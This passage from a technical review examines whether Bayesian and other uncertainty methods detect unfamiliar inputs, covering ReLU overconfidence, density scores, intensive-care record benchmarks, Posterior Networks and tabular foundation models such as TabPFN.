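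Henning and colleagues compared the kernels on data from two Gaussian clusters. With the RBF kernel, the posterior spread was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, the spread did not follow the data. The researchers also sampled the posteriors of finite networks, with layers of 5 and 100 units, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that usually approximates a posterior more closely than variational inference. At moderate widths, the spread looked like that of the infinitely wide network, so poor approximation is unlikely to explain why it did not follow the data. Henning and colleagues acknowledge that they used only low-dimensional data.

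In the longer follow-up, D'Angelo and Henning applied an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The least uncertain clothing image had a lower uncertainty than the most uncertain test digit. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not by how much.

They also found that changing the architecture can bring the prior closer to the RBF kernel. Replacing ReLU with a cosine function did this on the cluster data. Networks whose units respond to the distance from a centre worked near the origin, but they became more certain again further out because their prior variance shrinks there. The weight prior also affected uncertainty away from the data, which differed greatly between two versions of one network that both fitted the data but had differently scaled prior variances. Some methods choose a weight prior that imitates a given Gaussian process,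 but the user has to specify the region where the imitation should hold, and an unknown input may fall outside it.

A prior that detects unknown inputs well can be worse for prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel reduced the squared error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range. That low uncertainty is correct if the pattern continues there. A user who still wants those inputs flagged needs a separate detector.

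The prior matters, according to two papers. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) tested ensembles on eight tabular data sets from the UCI repository. The average AUROC was 0.844 with a function prior that had a short length scale, compared with 0.749 with a prior made from random ReLU networks and 0.734 for an ensemble trained on resampled data. The 0.844 may be slightly too high because it came from the best of several settings, but a gap of almost 0.1 is large. In a one-dimensional test, the two weaker ensembles became confident in the gaps between training clusters, although their predictions there were inaccurate. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes the same weakness in variational networks and proposes putting the prior on the distribution that produces the data instead of on the weights.

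### Confidence very far from the data

ReLU classifiers often don't become steadily less certain as an input moves further from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà show why in *Know Your Limits* (2021), which followed poor results in earlier tests on medical records.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function $Vx + a$ in each, with one logit per label. If one feature keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. If the logits for two labels are $2x$ and $x$, the probability of the first label is 0.73 at $x = 1$ and 0.99995 at $x = 10$, and it can barely increase after that.

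Averaging several networks doesn't prevent this, because each one converges to its own fixed prediction. If four of five networks converge to label A and the fifth to label B, the average converges to (0.8, 0.2) as the feature grows. Ulmer and Cinà prove that four common scores also converge to fixed values: the highest probability, the variance across networks, the predictive entropy and the mutual information. The proof covers any finite set of ReLU networks, but assumes that $V$ has no zero entries in any network's final region, so that every logit keeps changing.

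They illustrated the theorem on two interlocking crescents of points. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open regions of constant certainty. These regions were less obvious in an ensemble whose training pulled each member towards a different random starting point. The assumption about $V$ can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to an axis, but in one of their plots only about 6% of the points had a zero entry in $V$.

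A fixed score isn't necessarily a low one, though. The five networks above have a predictive entropy of 0.72 bits, which could well exceed the detection threshold however far away the input is. If all five agreed, the entropy would be zero and the far input would look familiar. The theorem explains why uncertainty stops growing, but whether detection fails depends on the level at which it stops. Ulmer and Cinà don't establish how that level depends on the diversity of the networks.

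Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, had already put a limit on it for classifiers with two labels. Such a classifier needs only one logit. Give the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution, and let $m$ and $v$ be the resulting mean and variance of the logit. The probability of the first label is then approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}\right)$$

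where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. Multiplying the whole input by a large number $\delta$ makes both the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow in proportion to $\delta$, so their ratio approaches a constant. If $m = 2\delta$ and $v = 16\delta^2$, the confidence tends to 0.69, whereas a network with the single logit $2\delta$ would approach 1. In general, the limit is at most

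$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the last layer's weights and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. Kristiadi and colleagues derive a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights. The result relies on the approximation above, but it doesn't require the Gaussian to be an accurate posterior.

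The two theorems are compatible, since confidence settles at a constant in both. In the example, 69% of the weight settings predict the first label. Each setting becomes fully confident, as Ulmer and Cinà's argument implies, and the average over all of them settles at 0.69. But a practical method may draw only a few samples. If the mean of the logit were twice its standard deviation, the full average would settle near 0.98. Ten samples would have about a 79% chance of all predicting the same label, in which case their average would approach full confidence.

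The bound also doesn't imply that the model is less certain on far inputs than on near ones. In a network without bias terms, confidence rises toward its limit as $\delta$ grows. In the example, it rises from 0.68 at $\delta = 1$ to 0.69. The experiments went better than this partly because Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance to give good predictions on known images and high entropy on random noise images, which stood in for unknown inputs.

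They tested the method on real unknown images and on noise images with every value multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tasks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Known images | Unknown images | Ordinary network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.896 |
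| MNIST | scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The last-layer method helped greatly on most of the scaled noise but by at most 0.03 on real images. It failed on noise with MNIST, where its average confidence was still 99.9%. This shows that a Gaussian over the last layer isn't always enough to make a model uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only two labels.

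Scaled noise may be more relevant outside images. Pixel values have a maximum, but a table can easily contain a weight in grams where the model expects kilograms. Words and categories can't be scaled this way, and Ulmer and Cinà leave discrete features to future work. They also leave open whether their theorem extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that is common in language models.

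Part of the problem comes from converting logits to probabilities. If two networks give the same label logit margins of 20 and 60, their probabilities are practically identical although their logits are far apart. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) therefore measures disagreement between corrected logits. This measure matched or clearly outperformed mutual information on a range of image tests, but it was only as good as predictive entropy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks.

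### More training data can weaken the signal

Li and colleagues raise a different objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unknown inputs. More training data makes the posterior narrower, so models sampled from it agree more, including on unknown inputs. They argue that with infinite data, a model would have no epistemic uncertainty left, yet unknown inputs would still exist.

They demonstrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a network with fixed weights. This is consistent with Kristiadi and colleagues' bound. If the standard deviation of the logit in the earlier example fell from $4\delta$ to $0.4\delta$, the confidence limit would rise from 0.69 to 0.9997. Raina and Schmah found the Bayesian advantage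 in experiments with at most 5,000 training images, which don't show what happens with much larger training sets.

However, the argument doesn't apply to every Bayesian model. It assumes that enough known data determines the function everywhere, which is plausible for a last layer with a fixed number of weights. But a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel keeps almost its full prior variance far from the training data, no matter how much data there is. So the objection is strongest against models with few uncertain parameters, each of which affects predictions everywhere.

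### Features that omit what is new

A density-based score doesn't rely on disagreement about labels, but it needs a representation in which unknown inputs look different from known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Classifying the training images had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs.

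To measure this loss in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector can't do this, because it has no examples of the unknown. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on difficult unknowns. This suggests that some of the information is missing or hard to use. It doesn't show that the remaining error is irreducible, as Li and colleagues claim, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

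A model's features often contain the information needed to detect unknown inputs, but it is mixed with irrelevant information. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, detection with the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others. The relative Mahalanobis score, which estimates which directions are useful from known data alone, did not achieve the same improvement.

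Li and colleagues also tested scores based on label probabilities. They used fourteen networks trained on ImageNet or adapted to it, and three sets of unknown images. Across these, a threshold on the highest label probability that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 66.5% of the unknown ones. The networks were about as confident on pictures of stripes as on familiar images. They were rightly unsure how to label known photographs that contained several objects, which made those photographs hard to distinguish from unknown ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

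One of their tests, on text, used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95% threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering data set. The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those pairs use the same three labels and a model that labels them correctly need not abstain.

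The usual remedies did not solve the problem in these experiments. Combining features with logits gave no consistent gain. Training the network to give uncertain predictions on a set of outlier images improved detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects looked different. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for unknowns similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown class, detected bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters or mice.

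The paper concludes that a classifier trained only on known classes measures the wrong thing, because it detects unusual features or uncertain labels rather than whether an input comes from a different distribution. The ICML version, *Position* (2025), makes this case about supervised classifiers specifically. The examples show that such a classifier can't guarantee detection, but not that it is useless, since an imperfect signal can still catch many unknown inputs.

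Some failures come from faulty tests instead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which describes itself as complementary to the critique by Li and colleagues, found that one benchmark's unknowns included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which collects unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set, supports the critique. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, every supervised detector tested accepted most of the unknown ones.

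*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that known classes become more distinct from layer to layer of a network, while unknown images overlap with them more by the end of the network. Adding information about an input's path through the layers reduced the FPR95 of the relative Mahalanobis score in 150 of 160 comparisons.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on a single domain and used a second, "teacher" network to guide their training. Averaged over eight benchmarks, this reduced the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 25.6% to 13.9% on unknowns from outside the domain. Using the teacher's features directly gave a still lower FPR95 of 1.1% on those unknowns, but 81.2% on new classes within the domain. This harder task, which the paper calls "largely unsolved", is the one that matters most for many applications outside images. A system that reads heart recordings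 will rarely receive anything else, but it may well receive a recording of an unfamiliar disorder.

### Why the density of raw inputs can mislead

Modelling the inputs directly avoids relying on features trained to predict labels, but it often gives simple inputs a high probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a typical run of 100 tosses has about 60 heads, yet a run of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular run with 60. An alarm that flags low-probability runs would therefore never flag 100 heads, even though that run is clearly atypical. An image model that has learned mainly to predict each pixel from its neighbours can make the same kind of error, because smooth or repetitive images are easy to predict.

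Better models don't necessarily detect unknown inputs better. Li and colleagues trained models of different sizes on photographs of faces and tested them with CIFAR-10 images as the unknown inputs. Detection eventually got worse as the models assigned higher probability to new face images. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, was very poor at detecting textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. It could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately even though it hadn't trained on them.

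Density also depends on the scale used to record a value. Suppose a laboratory value $x$ has density $e^{-x}$. The density is 0.99 at 0.01 and 0.37 at 1, so the smaller value looks more normal. If the laboratory records $\log x$ for the same patients, the density becomes $xe^{-x}$, which is 0.0099 for the smaller value and 0.37 for the larger, so the larger value now looks more normal.

The ratio $p_{\text{unknown}}(x)/p_{\text{known}}(x)$ avoids this because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that such ratios are a principled method, not just a patch for failed density scores. The ratio's usefulness still depends on how well the chosen $p_{\text{unknown}}$ approximates the real distribution of unknown inputs.

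### Choosing a distance for other kinds of data

The RBF kernel worked on the cluster data because ordinary distance measured unfamiliarity well there. Even with that kernel, D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between uncertainty and data density probably becomes much weaker in high dimensions. The first task for a new kind of data is therefore to find a prior or representation that puts inputs far apart when they differ in important ways.

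In a table, the distance between rows depends on the units, so a column counts for far more in grams than in kilograms. Rescaling the columns fixes this but gives an irrelevant column the same weight as an important one. In text, "the patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. In a sensor recording, shifting a brief spike by one time step can make two almost identical signals look as far apart as two unrelated ones.

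The right distance also depends on what the user wants to detect. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If both species are equally common, each dog breed is much rarer than each cat breed, so dogs would count as more unusual than cats under a model of individual breeds. That makes no sense if the aim is to detect other animals, for which a model of the two species would be better. A vet looking for unfamiliar breeds would still need the model of individual breeds.

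D'Angelo and Henning suggest checking the choice without collecting unknown inputs, by generating inputs on which the model is certain and seeing whether they resemble the training data. They illustrated this only with a small example, and searching a large input space would be much harder. With tabular data, though, the generated inputs would be easy to inspect. If the model is highly certain about a three-year-old with forty years of work experience, its uncertainty doesn't reflect how unlike the training data an input is.

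## Does it work on tables such as medical records?

An intensive-care record can contain a heart rate, a blood pH, a diagnosis code and several blanks. A neural network accepts only numbers, so the hospital has to convert each record first, and the conversion can erase whatever made the patient unusual.

Numeric columns are usually rescaled by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the dependence on units, as long as future records use the same ones. Categories usually get one column each, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. Every pair of diagnoses is then equally far apart, so two kinds of pneumonia are as far apart as pneumonia and a broken leg.

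Missing values are harder to handle. A common solution is *mean imputation*, which replaces a missing value with the column's average. After standardising, that average is 0, so a patient with no measurements becomes a row of zeros at the centre of the data. A density-based score would usually rate this patient as very typical. Adding columns that mark missing values avoids this problem. These columns can also be informative, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about.

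### A ward that opened after training

A Bayesian linear model shows how much depends on these choices, because its posterior is exact. Suppose a hospital predicts recovery time from age and ward. Ward A is the baseline, and every other ward has its own column. Each weight has a prior variance of 1. The epistemic variance of the prediction for a row $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x) \mid D] = x^\top S x$$

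where $S$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights.

Ward D is on the hospital's list but opened after training, so its column was 0 in every training row. The column's weight never affected a training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If a patient in ward A has an epistemic variance of 0.02, an otherwise identical patient in ward D has a variance of 0.02 + 1 = 1.02. This higher variance flags the unfamiliar category without a separate detector.

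The signal disappears if preprocessing maps ward D to "other". With 50 training patients in "other" and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance of that weight is roughly 1/51, so the total variance is only about 0.04. Some encoders instead put zeros in all the ward columns for an unlisted ward. This makes the row identical to that of a patient in ward A, so the variance stays at 0.02.

A classifier's confidence may hardly change even when the variance increases. If these were variances of a logit with a mean of 2, the approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues use would give a confidence of 0.88 in ward A and 0.84 in ward D. Many familiar patients also get a confidence of 0.84, so a detector would have to use the variance itself.

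Impossible combinations are harder to detect than new categories. Pregnancy and prostate cancer are each common enough that the model learns their weights well. If each weight has a variance of 0.01 and they are nearly independent, a record with both has a variance of only about 0.04. A column for the combination would fix this, since its weight would still be at the prior, but 100 yes-or-no columns form 4,950 pairs. Many ordinary patients would also have some harmless pair that the training data did not contain.

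### Tree ensembles

*Gradient-boosted trees*, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, compete with neural networks on tables. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the columns and gives the same prediction to every row that ends up in the same leaf. If no test has a temperature threshold above 39 °C, each tree gives a row the same prediction whether its temperature is 40 or 4,000, so the trees' predictions also vary by the same amount in both cases. Confidence therefore doesn't grow as it does in a ReLU network, but the variation also doesn't reveal that 4,000 is an error.

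*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compared boosted trees with neural networks on tasks with ordered labels. With an ensemble of networks, epistemic uncertainty detected unknown inputs much better than aleatoric or total uncertainty on every data set. With an ensemble of trees, epistemic uncertainty was not always the best of the three. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar rows ending up in leaves with mixed labels, which increases aleatoric uncertainty instead. If so, the usual advice to detect unknown inputs with mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, may not apply to trees.

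Trees also have no hidden layer to supply features for a Mahalanobis score. A density-based detector for a tree ensemble must use either the original columns, where choosing a distance is hardest, or features from another model.

### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, tested detection on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They used 21,139 stays, 13% of which ended in death. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. For each of 17 clinical variables, they computed six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, over seven time windows, which gave 714 columns.

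Some experiments left one group of patients out of training and used it as the unfamiliar test data. The groups were emergency or planned admissions, men or women, ethnic groups, and patients with a particular diagnosis such as epilepsy or kidney failure. Other experiments corrupted ordinary records by multiplying one column by up to 1,000.

Three of the methods used the entropy of an averaged prediction: an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, and five logistic regressions trained on resampled data. The fourth was a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses a row and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct rows like those in training, so a large error suggests that a row is unlike the training data.

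The autoencoder had an AUROC above 0.5 on every patient group. It clearly did better than the other methods for groups defined by sex, ethnicity or type of admission, but the methods were about equal for new diagnoses. The prediction-based scores were near 0.5 for most groups. They did best on emergency admissions but gave planned admissions *lower* uncertainty than familiar patients. On corrupted records, only the autoencoder was reliable, and the ensembles often became more certain. The same happened with a table of bank customers.

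The result for planned admissions is less alarming than it looks, because the models still predicted those patients' deaths well. Only 3.4% of them died, compared with 14.8% of emergency patients, and entropy is low when the outcome is easy to predict, whether or not the patient resembles those in the training data. Meijerink and colleagues found that the ensembles tended to be more uncertain about the groups they predicted badly, and consider this probably the most important property.

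They also defend some confident extrapolation. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, it can reasonably predict a very high risk at 100 °C. But in a hospital, a recorded temperature of 100 is more likely to be in Fahrenheit (37.8 °C), so the confident prediction would probably be wrong.

The autoencoder can be a poor guide to when a model should abstain. When the models were trained with extra weight on deaths, leaving out the patients about whom the ensemble was most uncertain improved predictions for the rest, but leaving out those with the largest reconstruction errors made predictions slightly worse. Meijerink and colleagues suggest that some of the sickest patients are unusual but easy to classify, so the autoencoder rejects cases that the classifier would have got right.

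### The same patients, a harsher conclusion

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, used the same MIMIC-III stays and added 38,072 stays from eICU, which covers many hospitals across the United States. They kept the 14 variables that both sources record, which gave 588 columns, and filled missing values with averages.

They also tested more methods. The Bayesian ones were Monte Carlo dropout and a network trained by variational inference. The ensembles included an *anchored* ensemble, whose members are pulled towards different starting points. For every method that makes several predictions, they tried the standard deviation, the entropy and the mutual information. The density-based methods were an ordinary autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which fits a Gaussian that varies mainly along a few directions.

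When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a random column by factors from 10 to 10,000, most prediction-based methods got worse at detecting the corrupted records as the error grew, and their AUROC ended far below 0.5. The exceptions were the density-based methods, the anchored ensemble and the variational network. But the variational network predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III, compared with about 0.85 for most of the others. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions for corrupted records disagreed with one another mainly because it had never fitted the data well. The anchored ensemble is more promising because its AUROC for predicting death was 0.84.

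Of the patient groups left out of training, only newborns were detectable. On the other groups, the density-based methods did badly and the classifiers did worse. The number of columns in which a group differs significantly from the training patients is a poor guide to whether individual patients are detectable. Many of the groups differed significantly in a large share of the columns (70% for newborns and 64% for planned admissions). But with 10,000 patients in each group, a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations between the averages is highly significant, yet using that column to tell the groups apart gives an AUROC of just 0.51.

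The two studies share two authors, and both found that ensembles usually miss unfamiliar patients. They differ in tone partly because they count different things as failures. Meijerink and colleagues accept confident predictions about unfamiliar patients if they tend to be right, while Ulmer and colleagues emphasise a case where they weren't. When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data, the models barely detected these patients as unfamiliar. The AUROC for predicting death among them was only 0.71 to 0.75, except for the variational network, which scored 0.43. In Meijerink and colleagues' earlier study, the ensembles detected emergency admissions better than any other group. The studies used different columns and network settings, but neither tested which of these differences changed the result.

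The emergency test is also odd because emergencies made up 87% of the stays. The models therefore had to learn from the remaining 2,840 stays and treat most of the hospital's patients as unknown.

A third test used each database as the unknown data for the other. The density-based methods did best. The variational network and the anchored ensemble did well with models trained on MIMIC-III, but not with models trained on the other database. But most of the models predicted death in the unfamiliar database about as well as in their own, with an AUROC of roughly 0.87. A hospital that abstained on every patient from a new source would therefore not make its predictions more accurate. Whether detecting the new source counts as a success depends on whether the hospital wants to detect changes in its data or unreliable predictions.

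Because no detector was clearly best, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) offers guidelines for choosing a detector for each medical data set.

### A larger benchmark of detectors

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. Seven detectors modelled the patients' data directly. The other 17 used the outputs or internal features of a network trained to predict death, and each was tested with three kinds of network. The "far" unknowns came from the other database. The "near" unknowns were patients from the same database who differed in age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission or first care unit.

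The table gives AUROC scores for some of the methods. "ResNet" is a network with connections that skip layers, and "transformer" is one that can weigh each column in relation to the others. The known patients were those from the cardiovascular unit in the care-unit test, those over 70 in the age test, and Caucasian patients in the ethnicity test.

| Method | eICU known, MIMIC-IV unknown | MIMIC-IV known, eICU unknown | Care unit (MIMIC-IV) | Age (MIMIC-IV) | Ethnicity (eICU) | One column × 10 (eICU) | One column × 1,000 (eICU) |
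|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.797 | 0.570 | 0.554 | 0.800 | 0.899 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.897 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.905 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 | 0.611 | 0.702 | 0.877 |
| Deep Gaussian process (DUE) | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.639 | 0.887 |
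| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.458 | 0.795 | 0.626 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.517 | 0.787 |
| Highest probability, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.168 |
| Highest probability, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.509 | 0.713 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting far unknowns is nearly a solved problem, but detecting near unknowns is not. The claim about far unknowns holds for a few methods, including PPCA, a fairly simple statistical model from 1999. But choosing a method from one test is risky. The normalizing flow, which learns a density by transforming the data into a Gaussian, perfectly separated unknown MIMIC-IV patients from known eICU patients, yet on the care-unit test it usually rated the unknown patients as *more* typical than the known ones.

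Even an AUROC near 0.8 leaves many errors. In the care-unit test, at a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the variational autoencoder misclassified about 72% of the other. The paper doesn't specify which group is which. In the age test, every method performed close to chance, although checking the patient's age would separate the two groups perfectly.

The relative Mahalanobis score was one of the better scores on images, but here it did much worse than the plain version in almost every test. The number of classes may explain this, because the relative score uses only the directions that separate them. There can be hundreds of such directions with a thousand classes of photographs, but only one with two outcomes, death and survival.

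Confidence was a poor way to detect unusual records, as Ulmer and Cinà's theorem about ReLU networks would suggest. When a column's value was 1,000 times too large, the ResNet was usually more confident than on the original record. The transformer did better, but in a two-dimensional example it also became more confident in some directions away from the data. The transformer predicted death best of the three networks, but the ResNet usually gave better detection with distance-based scores, so choosing the more accurate classifier would not have given the best detector.

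This benchmark is better evidence about density-based scores than about Bayesian networks, because it includes no Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles or networks with a posterior over all their weights. The closest method is DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features and was rarely among the best. The benchmark also excludes patients with missing values in the chosen columns, so the results don't show how well any of the detectors work on imputed data.

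### Turning density into evidence

*Posterior Networks* combine a density model with a Bayesian calculation of label probabilities. They belong to *evidential deep learning*, which the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) covers. These methods use a single network to output a distribution over the label probabilities, so they do not need many samples of the weights.

The distribution is a *Dirichlet*, which has one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$. These numbers work like counts of past examples. The predicted probability of a class is its count divided by the total, and a larger total means less epistemic uncertainty.

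Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, obtain the counts from a density. An encoder network first turns the input $x$ into a short list of features $z$. A normalizing flow for each class then estimates how dense that class is at $z$, and the counts are

$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$. The 1 comes from a prior under which all label probabilities are equally plausible. Suppose there are two classes with 500 examples each.

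| Input | Density, class A | Density, class B | Counts | Probability of A | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class A | 0.2 | 0.001 | 101 and 1.5 | 0.985 | 102.5 |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 51 and 51 | 0.5 | 102 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1.0005 and 1.0005 | 0.5 | 2.001 |

The ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs have the same label probabilities, but their total counts differ. The calculation resembles the Dirichlet process mixture that Linderman and colleagues applied to images, which also multiplies class sizes by densities. However, a Posterior Network has no term for a new class, and when there is little evidence, it assigns equal probabilities to the known classes.

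A Posterior Network can't assign high counts everywhere, because each density must integrate to 1. But the densities are defined over the features the network computes, not over the original records, so an unfamiliar patient whose features match those of a typical member of class A still gets a high total count. The counts also depend on the scale of the features. Shrinking two features by a factor of 10 each makes the densities 100 times larger, so a total count of 100 doesn't mean that the training data contained 100 similar patients.

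Charpentier and colleagues tested the Posterior Network on two numeric tables. The main one, Sensorless Drive, has 49 columns derived from the electric currents in motors, and 11 classes. They left two classes out of training and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random scoring gets a value equal to the share of known rows in the test, which need not be 0.5. The Posterior Network scored 0.89. A deep ensemble scored 0.51 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.41, both judged by the variance of their predictions. The Posterior Network's accuracy on known classes was 98.0% or 99.5%, depending on the type of flow, and the ensemble's was 99.4%.

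That is a large gain from a method that needed no unknown rows in training. Much of it depended on training the encoder and the density together, since fitting the same kind of flow to the features of an already trained network gave 0.72. A hospital could add this kind of detector to an existing classifier, but should expect a smaller gain. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to medical records, since the method wasn't tested on categories or blanks in either table.

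*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier et al., 2022) extends the idea to numeric predictions and counts. It uses one density for all the features instead of one per class. This density determines how many observations the network's prediction counts as for each input, and a Bayesian update combines the prediction with the prior. Suppose the prior estimate of a hospital stay is 4 days and counts as one observation, while the network predicts 10 days. If the prediction counts as 99 observations, the combined estimate is 9.94 days. If the patient is unfamiliar and the prediction counts as 0.01 observations, the estimate is 4.06 days, with high uncertainty. The paper reports competitive detection of unfamiliar inputs in classification, numeric prediction and count prediction.

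More recently, *probly* (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet and found that Posterior Networks and another evidential method were among the worst at detecting unknown images. This doesn't refute the result on tables, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and far more complicated inputs than Sensorless Drive, but it makes independent tests on other tables more important.

### Tabular work since 2025

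Some recent work tries to classify unfamiliar rows correctly instead of abstaining. In *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) train an encoder to represent two noisy copies of each row similarly, while a second network reconstructs the original row. An ordinary classifier then uses the encoder's features. They report that, across ten tables, this method generally classified unfamiliar rows better than rival networks and boosted trees, and that it ran on an ordinary processor.

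Their way of selecting unfamiliar rows makes the result hard to interpret. They applied existing detectors to each table, set the thresholds by looking at graphs of the scores, and took a drop in a simple model's accuracy as confirmation that the selected rows were unfamiliar. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income, accuracy fell from 80% to 27%. Random guessing between the two labels would have got about 50%. The selected rows may therefore describe people who resemble those in the training data but whose incomes are hard to predict, and a drop in accuracy does not distinguish these rows from unfamiliar ones.

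The ensembles with a short-length-scale function prior are more direct evidence that a Bayesian choice can help on tables. But they were tested on only eight UCI tables, a small sample given how much the results for patients varied between groups. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) makes broader tests possible, with 790 data sets containing meaningful real-world anomalies, 856 containing statistical outliers and 800 artificial data sets. ADBench, the previous standard collection, has 57. These benchmarks are for outlier detection, which doesn't require a classifier, so they suit density-based scores best. Testing disagreement between posterior samples also requires labels for the known rows. *CCD* (2026) studies detection in tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables before they are used on a new one.

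## Do tabular models trained to imitate Bayesian inference recognise unfamiliar rows?

A hospital that uses a tabular foundation model doesn't have to choose its own prior, because the developers have already built one into the network. The best known of these models, TabPFN and TabICL, are *prior-data fitted networks*, or PFNs. Their developers train them on millions of artificial tables, after which they can predict labels in a real table without further training. The first TabPFN was designed for up to 1,000 rows, while TabICL handles up to 500,000, according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025).

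### Training and use

Müller and colleagues introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). The method starts with a simulator that produces random tables. TabPFN's simulator combines random neural networks with *structural causal models*, in which each column depends on the columns that cause it, plus noise. Training repeats four steps.

1. The simulator draws a random rule $\phi$ for generating rows.
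2. It generates a table of labelled rows with that rule.
3. A transformer receives some of the rows with their labels (the *context*) and others without (the *queries*).
4. It outputs label probabilities for the queries, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the hidden labels more probable.

The simulator is the prior, since it determines which rules are common, and the context is the data. The posterior over rules never appears explicitly. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, explain why the output still approximates the Bayesian answer. If $D$ is the context, $q_\theta$ the network's output and $p$ the exact predictive distribution, the average loss is

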